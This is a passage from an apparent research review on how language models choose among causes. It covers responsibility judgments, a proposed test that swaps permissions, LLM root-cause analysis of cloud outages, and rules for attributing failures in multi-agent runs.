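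None of this tests causal selection, because Dettki and colleagues asked about facts the judge didn't know, such as whether the second contractor had failed. In a selection task, the judge knows that both contractors failed and has to decide which failure to call the cause. The stories in the study also don't describe either cause as forbidden. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier paper by Dettki and others on the same tasks, mentions causal attribution as a separate subject that it doesn't examine.

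Even a model that reasoned perfectly about probability could still select one cause over others. Quillien's correlation measure, applied correctly to the database incident, would give the freeze violation a much higher score than the delete right. The results of Dettki and colleagues may matter more at an earlier stage of an investigation, because a model that treats the causes it is given as the only possible ones may not check for a permission that is missing from the log.

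In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish that one thing caused another. All the models they tested still inferred that it did. This is closer to an error in identifying causes than to one in selecting among them, and it concerns general claims, such as whether a treatment works. It doesn't contradict the results of Dettki and colleagues, who told the models which causal relationships held.

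### Responsibility and blame

If Sytsma is right that the ordinary idea of a cause is close to the idea of responsibility, research on how models assign responsibility is relevant too. In the largest recent study, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues gave 32 models 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame somebody deserved. The possible answers were "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

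In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows the workers are there but chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows takes part in the strike. The workers are injured, and the model has to judge each of the three people. Two psychology experts supplied the human answers, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok 4.3, gave the same answer as the experts 58% of the time.

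Yu and colleagues also studied the internal computations of five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect features of the story from the numbers a model computes just before it answers. The features included whether the person acted intentionally and whether they had an obligation to prevent the harm. In the three largest models, the probes identified these two features with close to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

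A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers altered the model's internal numbers directly. For example, they shifted the numbers in the direction that the probe associated with more obligation, then checked whether the model assigned more responsibility or blame. As controls, they used shifts in random directions and in directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. Intention and obligation had the most consistent influence. In the later-middle layers of all five models, strengthening either one tended to raise judgments of both responsibility and blame, and weakening it tended to lower them.

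Obligation is the feature closest to a prescriptive norm, so these results make it plausible that a broken duty would affect a model's choice of cause. They don't show that it does, because Yu and colleagues didn't ask what caused the harm or vary how unusual anyone's behaviour was. A model's judgements of responsibility and cause can also differ, since it might hold the agent responsible for breaching the freeze and still name both the breach and the delete right as causes.

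Models may not reach such judgments the way people do. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues found that models judged people mostly by how much they did, while human judges also considered how hard somebody had tried and could have tried. *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), a follow-up with ten models, found that this difference appeared when the joint effort failed but not when it succeeded.

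In most formal models of causal selection, norms matter because they affect which alternatives people imagine. A judge who considers only what actually happened would not have this reason to favour the abnormal factor. If a language model that judged this way still named the rule-breaker, it would probably be responding to the broken rule itself, and there would be no reason to expect its preference to reverse in disjunctive cases. Incident reports are also about failures, so the difference that Xiang and colleagues found could matter in practice, but their tasks concerned effort in shared work and didn't ask anyone to choose a cause.

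### A test that swaps the permission

Finding out how a model selects causes requires varying normality and causal structure independently. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this than most research. It repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and it covers the work of Icard, Kominsky and Knobe on norms and causal ratings. Across the studies, the models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. No published study appears to have varied both normality and causal structure independently in tests of a model released in 2026.

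Such a test would be easy to run. In one possible story, a company's server runs a billing script and a payroll script. An undiscovered fault makes the server crash if both run at once. Company policy allows only the billing script to run on Mondays. One Monday, both start at nine o'clock and the server crashes. The tester would then ask the model which script caused the crash.

The second version is identical except that the policy allows only the payroll script. Two more versions change the fault so that either script alone can crash the server. Both scripts always start at the same moment, so the model can't simply name the latest event, and the order in which the story mentions them should alternate. The scripts should be unrelated to the model that answers, since a model may judge its own conduct differently.

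If the model names the billing script more often when the policy forbids it than when the policy allows it, only the permission can explain the difference. The two structures then separate several kinds of judge:

| Kind of judge | Both scripts needed | Either script enough |
|---|---|---|
| Selects as most adults do | Names the forbidden script | Names the permitted script |
| Responds only to the broken rule | Names the forbidden script | Names the forbidden script |
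| Prefers whatever is normal | Names the permitted script | Names the permitted script |
| Ignores the permission | No preference | No preference |

The young children in Ozdemir and Walker's star experiment preferred the normal event in both structures, but "normal" there meant reliable rather than permitted. A second set of stories should therefore define normal by frequency instead of policy, with one script that runs every Monday and another that almost never runs. The two sets should be kept separate because some models in *MoCa* leaned towards statistical norms and others towards prescriptive ones.

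The tester also checks whether the model understands how the crash happened. In a separate conversation, so that the questions don't hint at the answer, the tester asks whether the server would have crashed without the billing script, and whether it would have crashed without the payroll script. Both answers should be no if the crash required both scripts, and yes if either was enough. A model that names the forbidden script because it thinks the other one was harmless has misunderstood the incident and isn't selecting between two known causes. The check is needed because a model can give the expected answer without understanding the incident. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended little on whether it had correctly judged that an event contributed to the outcome.

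### How many stories it would take

If normality changed a model's answers by 25 points, as it did people's in *MoCa*, the model might name the billing script in 62.5% of stories when the policy forbids it and 37.5% when the policy allows it. The usual formula for the number of stories needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 59 stories per condition, or 236 across the four conditions. Using both permission versions of each story would usually reduce the number needed, because each story is then compared with itself.

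Disjunctive cases may need many more stories. In the casino game, the slope for abnormal deflation was about half the slope for abnormal inflation. If the same held for a model, the difference would be 12.5 points, and detecting it would take about 250 stories per condition. A smaller test might detect the preference for the forbidden script when both scripts are needed but miss its reversal when either is enough. The tester could wrongly conclude that the model ignores normality in disjunctive cases.

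The stories also have to be independent of one another. Asking a model about the two scripts a thousand times gives a precise estimate for only one story, and the answers may hardly vary. Rewriting a story with a new setting helps less than it seems to, because the versions share the same logic. HCR-Bench has 1,093 stories, but they are all derived from 163. New stories would be better than published ones, because a model may recognise a published story and its results.

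A forced choice between the scripts would reveal a preference but could exaggerate its practical importance. Some tests should allow "both" as an answer, since a model that answers "both" whenever it can would produce more complete reports than one that names a single script. Varying the question would also help, because Samland and Waldmann's argument that "cause" can mean accountability also applies to models, which learned the word from people. If a model names only the forbidden script when asked what caused the crash, but names both when asked which scripts had to run for the crash to happen, a company could get a fuller report by changing the question on its incident form.

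## How AI fault diagnosis treats anomalies

The story of the two scripts describes both causes in a few sentences, but an AI system diagnosing a real outage has to find the causes among millions of measurements, most of them unrelated to the failure. Engineers call this root cause analysis, which means tracing a failure from its symptoms back to the fault that started it. The systems that do it rely heavily on anomalies and tend to favour them as explanations. However, the anomaly they name often had no part in causing the failure, so this tendency is not a clear example of the abnormal-cause effect.

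### From telemetry to a named fault

Most of the research concerns microservices, small programs that call one another and together make up an application. A fault in one produces symptoms in others. For example, in an online shop that researchers use as a test system, a slow shipping service also slows the checkout and the front page.

Such a system constantly records data about itself, called telemetry. It comes in three kinds:

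- Metrics are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as processor load.
- Logs are the text messages that programs write as they run, such as "connection refused".
- Traces follow each user's request from service to service and show how long every call took.

No model can read all of this at once. OpenRCA, a widely used benchmark, has 335 incidents and more than 523 million lines of telemetry, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* Many systems therefore shrink the data before the model sees it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, describe the usual steps:

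1. Take the telemetry from the incident window, the period in which engineers suspect the failure occurred.
2. Give each signal an anomaly score, a number for how far it departs from a comparison period.
3. Discard every signal whose score is not above a threshold.
4. Write the remaining signals into a prompt, grouped by component, with their scores and a map of which components call which.
5. Have the model reason about the prompt and name the faulty component, and often the type and time of the fault.

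For a metric, the score is |v − μ|/σ, where v is the value in the window furthest from the average, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in the comparison period, typically the few minutes around the incident. The usual threshold is 3. If processor load averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a peak of 60% would score 4 and be passed to the model, while a peak of 50% would score 2 and be left out. For logs, the score is the number of messages containing words like "error" or "crash", and for traces it is the number of slow calls. A single such message or call is enough to be passed to the model.

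This filter selects abnormal signals before the model receives any data. Suppose a monitoring tool recorded the agent's delete right in the invented database incident as 1 when the agent has it and 0 when it doesn't. The value would have been 1 every minute since launch, so v would equal μ and the signal could never pass the threshold. A model given only the filtered prompt could only guess that the delete right mattered, however fairly it weighs the causes in that prompt.

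The filter also doesn't account for rules, because the score measures only statistical abnormality. A script that runs during a change freeze produces the same metrics as one that runs on a permitted day.

### Ordinary signals with large scores

Lee and colleagues examined the prompts that such a filter produces for Bank, the part of OpenRCA that comes from a banking system. Bank covers ten days and 136 incidents, each caused by a deliberately injected fault. The researchers also ran the filter on ten-minute windows in which nothing had gone wrong.

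The filter flagged one memory metric in 97% of these fault-free windows. Memory use on that component rises and falls every five minutes as the software frees memory it no longer needs. The comparison period was only five minutes long and missed the full range of the cycle, so σ was too small and ordinary peaks looked extreme. When the researchers calculated μ and σ from the whole fault-free period instead, the rate fell to 4%.

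The logs had a similar problem. A routine message about freeing memory contains the words "Allocation Failure", so the filter flagged it on four components in 82–87% of fault-free windows. Those components were at fault in only 8–15% of the incidents where the message appeared. The faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of all incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%.

The anomaly score measures how far a signal has moved from its level a few minutes earlier. Some signals move a long way every five minutes, so a large score doesn't mean that an event is rare, and rarity is what mattered in the casino game. Someone who knew this system well and had the usual human preference for rare events would have ignored the memory metric.

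### Reasoning that the final answer ignores

To see how a model uses such prompts, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, diagnose 80 of the Bank incidents eight times each. Claude Opus 5 labelled the 640 runs, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In every run, Qwen3-4B compared several components and considered how the fault might have spread between them. But in 76% of runs it justified its final choice by a large anomaly score, and in 68% its choice did not match its own analysis of how the fault had spread. In 66%, it attributed another component's signal to the component it chose.

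In one of these runs, the model reasoned that the problem probably started upstream of a group of web servers. It then named one of the web servers as the cause, citing high memory use and frequent messages about freeing memory. The real fault was in an upstream component.

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. The results for FoundRoot-14B, a larger model that other researchers had trained for this task, don't depend on stated reasons. Its first answer was the component with the most anomalous metrics in 72% of cases. The model was right in 83% of the cases where the component with the most anomalous metrics was the actual cause, and in none of the others.

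Showing the small model a worked example didn't reliably help. With no example, its first answer was correct 16% of the time. An example from an incident with the same culprit raised accuracy to 56%, but only to 21% when the researchers hid the component names. An example with a different culprit lowered accuracy to 9%, and 44% of the answers copied the culprit's name from the example.

Stronger models did better on the same kind of prompt, but not by much. Across the three OpenRCA datasets, Claude Opus 5 gave a completely correct answer for 10.5% of incidents and GPT-5.6 Sol for 10.6%, compared with 3.7–3.9% for three small models. A completely correct answer gets every requested item right, such as the component, the type of fault and the time. Lee and colleagues did not analyse the stronger models' reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether those models also favoured large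 scores.

### Telling the model what is normal

Their first remedy adds the missing information to the prompt. For each signal, the system counts how often it passes the threshold when nothing is wrong:

r = fault-free windows in which the signal passes the threshold / all fault-free windows

The prompt then includes this rate next to the anomaly score, for example "fires in 0.39% of normal windows". It also reorders the components, starting with the one whose rarest signal is least common in normal operation.

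A signal is stronger evidence of a fault when it rarely passes the threshold in normal windows. Suppose a signal always passes when its component is at fault. If it also passes in 97% of normal windows, seeing it pass multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. If it passes in 0.39% of normal windows, seeing it pass multiplies the odds by about 256. The original prompt presented both signals the same way.

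On Bank, the first component in the new list was the cause in two-thirds of incidents, compared with 8% for the component with the largest score in the old prompt. Half a day of fault-free history was nearly enough for these gains. With only 1.7 hours, the full system's accuracy on Bank fell by 29.1 points, because many ordinary signals seemed to occur only during faults.

With this remedy, the model gives more weight to what is rare, which brings it closer to how people select causes. This works well for injected faults, because they are designed to depart from normal operation. It would not help identify a standing hazard like the delete right. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that a signal that is frequent in normal operation can still be related to a failure.

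### Training the final choice

The second remedy addresses the gap between the model's analysis and its answer. The researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and had it finish the same diagnosis 16 times. When some endings were right and others wrong, they paired right endings with wrong ones and used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. If every ending was wrong, they gave the model a hint to obtain a correct one, then left the hint out of the training data. They also used pairs in which neither answer was entirely right to train the model to prefer the more complete one.

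The table shows the percentage of completely correct answers on incidents kept out of training. OpsAgent-14B, the strongest rival system on these datasets, uses a larger model and several agents that review one another's diagnoses.

| System | Telecom | Bank | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original prompt | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| OpsAgent-14B | 30.0 | 18.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, both remedies | 39.3 | 48.7 | 11.9 |

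Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-4B scored about 4% with the original prompt, 20% with the new prompt and 33% after training. The new prompt's better information about normal operation helped at least as much as training did. With the new prompt, the small model scored higher even without training than the two frontier models had with the original prompt, although the two sets of figures may cover different incidents.

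In one example, a machine in a cluster had failed, but its memory signal had an anomaly score of only 3.5, while a signal from another component scored 362. The front-end service had also logged two errors of a kind that never appeared in normal windows, but these were symptoms, recording only that an order had failed because another service had returned an error. Knowing which signals were rare was therefore not enough to identify the cause. Before training, the model mentioned the faulty machine in seven of eight attempts but identified it as the cause in only one. After training, it identified the machine as the cause in all eight.

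### Taking a symptom for the cause

Systems without a filtered prompt are useful to examine because such a prompt could make almost any model focus on anomalies. In the agent that comes with OpenRCA, one part plans the investigation and another writes code to query the raw telemetry. Kim and colleagues ran this agent on all 335 incidents with each of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a total of 1,675 runs. The share of completely correct diagnoses ranged from 3.9% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each run, and the researchers checked its classifications.

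In 39.9% of runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause. Typically, it accepted the first anomaly it found and didn't look further upstream. The rate was fairly similar for all five models, from 34.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 45.4% for GPT-5 mini. Two other mistakes were more common. The agent misinterpreted the data in 71.2% of runs and skipped a relevant component or metric in 63.9%.

Kim and colleagues then tested two changes to the agent's prompt. One warned it about frequent mistakes, including accepting the first anomaly as the root cause, and the other required it to state a hypothesis for each kind of metric. Neither meaningfully improved its diagnoses. The agent mentioned the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Having to state hypotheses made it look at more kinds of data, but it misread them about as often as before. The researchers tested these prompts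 only on Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of the five models, with 70 Bank incidents, so a stronger model might make better use of a warning.

Three of the researchers also worked on the study of fault-free profiles, and both studies relied on OpenRCA, so they aren't fully independent. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, another team, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), gave six open models a list of alerts and information about how the system's parts were connected, and asked for the three most likely faults. They ran 48,000 diagnoses and used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of them for 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

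Two of the 16 reasoning failures are close to the present question. Anchoring means settling on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. Confused provenance means blaming the component where a symptom appears instead of the one it came from. According to the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary of the same research, the most common failures were inventing evidence and relying on too little of it. Confused provenance appeared consistently in all the models, while anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models.

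Models that anchored were at least 15 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, a relative drop of at least 45%. This is a correlation, and difficult incidents may cause both anchoring and wrong answers. Confused provenance seemed to go with slightly better results, which Riddell and colleagues explain as an artefact of their scoring. A run that named the right component first and a symptom third counted both as correct and as having confused provenance. Their figures therefore can't show how much harm this mistake does.

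They also found that removing all trace-based alerts often improved accuracy. These alerts were so numerous that they buried rarer and more important signals.

### Diagnosing from a written description

Some systems diagnose faults from an engineer's description of the problem. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, gave models a summary of the rest, and asked for the root cause. They checked 375 answers by hand, 125 from each of three models, and judged 26.4% correct. Only seven matched the engineers' explanation precisely. The three models were GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's best systems.

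Engineers often describe a root cause in the form "A happened due to B". The models tended to repeat A, which was already in the summary, and get B wrong. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of the service, interface or database that handled them.

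This answer scored well on automatic measures that compare its wording with the engineers' explanation, because both mentioned file uploads and users. A company that judged its diagnostic tool by such a measure could therefore rate it highly for restating the symptom. The model could only have guessed the correct answer, though, because the summary contained no evidence of a configuration change.

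### Letting the model decide what to read

The most recent results are much better. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested models that were current in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 90 incidents from eight public datasets and compared three kinds of method:

| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
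| Published diagnostic agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model | 65–77% |

The figures for the last two rows are averages over three mid-priced models. In the simple set-ups, the model either received one large package of evidence or explored the raw telemetry with its own queries and code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right component in 74–87% of incidents in these set-ups. These percentages aren't comparable with the 10.5% for Claude Opus 5 because the models had to name only the component, not the type or time of the fault.

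NSigma, a method that doesn't use a language model, ranks components by how far their metrics deviate from normal. It was right 38.9% of the time, the best result among such methods. It did better when the fault was in one running copy of a service (55.0%) than when it was in the whole service (33.9%), because the problem shows up in an overloaded copy's own metrics. So a large anomaly is a useful clue for some faults. But if the newest models were right in at least 74% of incidents, then in at least a third of all incidents they correctly named a component that NSigma had not ranked first, so they can't simply have been picking the largest deviation.

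In one case, the errors appeared in the log of a shop's cart service. Messages about refused connections rose from 43 before the incident to 609 during it, while in-stock confirmations fell from 3,205 to zero. The log showed that the cart's calls to the inventory service had failed, so the model correctly named inventory as the cause, whereas an agent that stopped at the first anomaly would have named the cart.

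Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to who decides what the model reads. One published agent could follow only its built-in procedures, so if the procedure it chose had no step for logs, it never read them. This supports Kim and colleagues, who suspected that their agent's design was the main problem but had tested only one design.

### Several analysts with different methods

A diagnosis can also go wrong because somebody suggests a cause at the start. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in driverless mining trucks at Volvo, where the person who reports a problem often adds a theory about the cause. The system separates the theory from the observations and shows it to only one of several AI analysts. The others work from a neutral description, each with a different method. One compares the time and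 place of the failure with times and places where it could have happened but didn't. Another builds a fault tree, a diagram in which AND gates correspond to conjunctive structures and OR gates to disjunctive ones. The system ranks hypotheses higher when several analysts reach them independently.

On 12 past incidents, the system had the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. The system cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. Two engineers judged the explanations. One accepted a top-three hypothesis in 9 cases, and the other did so in 4.

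One incident resembled the lost database table. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop-off, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The truck had briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit, which switched the search off, so the software did not detect the edge. The reporter blamed the speed control, but the engineers repaired the mechanism that switched off the search.

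The unusual excess speed and this mechanism, which was part of the software's ordinary design, both contributed, just as the freeze violation and the delete right did. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. In the larger system, an analyst that had not seen the theory found the disabled search, but its hypothesis ranked only third because no other analyst had found it. Rewarding agreement can therefore favour the more obvious cause, especially when all the analysts run on the same model and may share its tendencies.

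Discarding the reporter's theory would also have been a mistake, because in another incident only the analyst that had seen the theory produced a hypothesis that both engineers rated fully correct.

### Wrong causes and unmentioned causes

Unlike participants in the psychologists' experiments, the systems described here have to work out what happened, and they use anomalies as evidence. Qwen3-4B made an identification error when it blamed a web server because of its routine memory cycle, which had nothing to do with the failure.

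Mistaking a symptom for the cause is harder to classify. If an agent blames the checkout when the shipping service was slow, it has failed to find the root cause. But the slow checkout may have slowed down the front page, which would make it a cause of that problem as well as an effect of the slow shipping service. Deciding this requires knowing whether the front page would have been fast if the checkout had responded normally. Kim and colleagues' 39.9% may include both cases like this and cases where the blamed symptom caused nothing further.

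The benchmarks make it difficult to detect selection because their answer keys are already selective. In OpenRCA, the right answer is the injected fault, so a system that always preferred the abnormal factor among several real causes would lose no marks. Some of the online-shop incidents have two injected faults, and the trained Qwen3-4B answered only 9.7% of those questions completely. Those faults occurred in the same half hour, but they need not have combined to cause one failure. In CloudIR-Bench, the answer is whatever the engineers chose to publish. The truck study used a finer scale, on which naming a real contributing factor earned three points out of five, but any score below four counted as incorrect.

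Researchers could test for selection by injecting a fault that does damage only because of an existing condition. Suppose a service develops a memory leak, meaning that it keeps taking memory without releasing it. A memory limit would normally restart the service before it did any harm, but somebody removed the limit months ago, so the leak crashes the whole machine. The telemetry and configuration records would show both factors. In a second version, the service has leaked harmlessly for months, and somebody removed the limit this morning. Both factors are necessary for the crash in each version, and the versions differ only in which factor is new. A system that names the leak in the first version and the missing limit in the second is selecting the abnormal cause, while one that names both each time gives engineers two things to repair.

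## How AI systems assign responsibility in failed multi-agent runs

When several AI agents share a task, one may plan, another search the web and a third write code, each building on the others' work. If the final answer is wrong, the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run and naming the agent and step responsible. Most research on it follows Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that labels each of 184 failed runs with one agent and one step.

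### The earliest decisive error

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the benchmark's definition as a formula. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step i with a correct one and let the run continue from there. If Z changes from 1 to 0, step i is a decisive error. A run may contain several decisive errors, so the target is the earliest:

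i* = min{i : correcting step i changes Z from 1 to 0}

The condition inside the brackets is the but-for test, applied to one action at a time. The "min" is a rule of causal selection because it picks one step from those that pass the test. *ReCast* (2026) adopts the same rule and adds that the other steps may also contain errors.

Suppose a manager asks a team of agents for the company's total sales in March, in euros:

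1. The coordinator assigns the work.
2. The researcher opens the file for February.
3. The analyst adds up the figures and converts them correctly.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the file with the request, approves the total.
5. The writer sends it to the manager.

The total would have been right if the researcher had opened the right file, or if the checker had noticed the wrong month and sent the work back. Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive errors, and the failure needed both, so this run has a conjunctive structure. Under the benchmark's rule, the researcher would be responsible only because step 2 comes before step 4. The company might have more reason to repair the checker, which could also catch other agents' mistakes.

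In a variant of this run, a converter replaces the checker. The researcher again opens the February file, the analyst adds up the figures, and at step 4 the converter uses last year's exchange rate. Either error alone is enough to make the total wrong, so the structure is disjunctive. The run would succeed only if both errors were corrected, so the formula identifies no decisive error, although two agents plainly made mistakes. The but-for test had the same problem with the two contractors who both failed to deliver.

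The definition also limits what can count as a cause. *ReCast* considers only the actions of models, so in the invented database incident the agent's script could be the correct answer but the delete permission could not, since no agent granted it during the run. "Correcting" a step also presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Even before a model reads the log, therefore, the task favours departures from what an agent should have done.

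### Other rules, other culprits

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, restarts a run from a chosen step and lets the agents decide again. Restarting early gives every later agent a new chance, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which restarting still measurably changes the outcome. That is the checker's step in the checker run and the researcher's step in the converter run, because redoing the conversion can't help once the team is using the February file.

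*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly addresses failures that no single correction would prevent. It assigns responsibility to the step whose correction reduces the failure most. A model corrects the steps in order, and each step gets credit for the improvement its correction adds to the earlier ones. If an answer can only be right or wrong, this rule selects the converter in the converter run, because correcting that step completes the repair.

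| Rule | Checker run (either correction is enough) | Converter run (only both are enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Researcher | Nobody |
| Latest step that can still change the outcome | Checker | Researcher |
| Largest reduction in failure | Researcher | Converter |

Wang and colleagues grade answers by how close they are in meaning to the right one, so a partial repair can earn partial credit. In one Who&When log, agents had to find a missing character in a short program. At step 8 a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the coordinator passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution. The method chose step 12, although correcting step 8 or step 9 would have partly solved the problem.

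Shah also proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among steps instead of choosing one. The method keeps some steps as they happened, reruns the others, and averages how much keeping a given step raises the chance of failure. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about zero.

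This division depends on what each agent usually does. Suppose the researcher opens a wrong file in one run in ten, and the checker misses such a mistake nine times in ten. With neither error held fixed, the team fails in 9% of reruns. Holding the researcher's error fixed raises that to 90%, holding the checker's raises it to 10%, and holding both raises it to 100%. Each agent's share is the average increase in the failure rate from holding its error fixed, first without the other agent's error held and then with it. The researcher's share is the average of 81 percentage points (from 9% to 90%) and 90 points (from 10% to 100%), or 85.5 points. The checker's is the average of 1 point (from 9% to 10%) and 10 points (from 90% to 100%), or 5.5 points.

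The method assigns nearly all the credit to the rarer error, as in abnormal inflation, although the calculation doesn't depend on imagination or a desire to blame. With the same error rates in the converter run, it assigns 0.045 to each agent, so it would not reproduce people's preference for the more normal factor in disjunctive cases.

Other researchers still name a single culprit but add rules about responsibility. When several repairs would work, Liao and colleagues prefer the step that introduced an error over steps that merely carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. Their rules also separate the author of a bad plan from the agent that executed it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) discounts errors that the agents later corrected themselves and breaks ties in favour of the first step that made recovery impossible. Its prompt calls for "a single agent name" and a single step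 number.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that there is one right answer about which step is responsible for a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 logs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In an example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable. Each analyst's view of what counts as an error depends on what they think the agent ought to have done, so the answer key itself reflects a prescriptive norm. The paper keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by how many experts chose them.

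### Scores and imagined corrections

The best results in the original Who&When study were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step, according to Arslan (2026) in *Audit Without Verification*. Scores have risen since. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the question directly to several recent models. The table compares some of their results with the best figures from two specialised methods. The longer runs come from a hand-designed system, and the shorter ones from teams assembled by software.

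| Method | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step | Shorter runs: agent | Shorter runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, best model for each set | – | 24.1% | – | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
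| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only about half of the benchmark (their percentages are all multiples of 1/28 or 1/63), and Wang and colleagues' method had access to the correct answer to each task. Even the best systems identify the labelled step in only about two-fifths of the longer runs and half of the shorter ones. Much of this weakness comes from the labels, according to In and colleagues. When they asked models about the same run several times, the models' answers included steps that different experts had marked.

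Almost all of these scores are based on hypothetical corrections. In Liao and colleagues' method, a model judges whether a repair would have saved the run, without carrying it out. They point out that this is consistent with Who&When's labels, which experts also assigned by judgement. Wang and colleagues have a model write the corrected steps and simulate the result. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, keep the definition of the earliest decisive step but state that their judge reasons from the log instead of executing the correction.

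Some researchers do rerun the agents. *AgenTracer* uses such replays and deliberately injected faults to label training data for a small model. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects one failure. This has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These methods give better evidence about what caused each failure, but like OpenRCA's injected faults, they give little evidence about causal selection because the right answer is abnormal by design.

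In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeat the whole task several times and look for actions that recur when it fails. Their method found the step responsible for the failure in 29.35% of Who&When runs. It could reveal a factor shared by many failures, which is often hard to see in reports on single incidents.

A rerun can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who says why an agent failed should restart it from a saved state with only the suspected factor changed, or use a method validated that way. To test how closely restarts match the original run, they saved 24 states of an environment whose tools fail at random and continued five copies of each with a fixed script in place of a model. The five copies always behaved alike, but they departed from the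 original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. The final results were the same throughout, so a researcher who looked only at success or failure would have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of a measured check of this kind for any of the existing replay methods they discuss.

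### An auditor that repeats accusations

Often no one has a full log, particularly if the agents belong to different companies, and an investigator has to rely on the agents' own reports. Arslan simulated a supply chain with six links, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, with one agent at each. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five links, equally often at each. Each defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. GPT-4.1 mini played all the agents in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other. A different model, Qwen3-30B in the main analysis, acted as auditor and had to name the link where the defect had entered.

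Arslan preregistered a prediction that making agents collectively rather than individually responsible for raising alarms would do more damage as more companies took part. The results did not support it. The informative findings came from the auditor, in mostly exploratory analyses.

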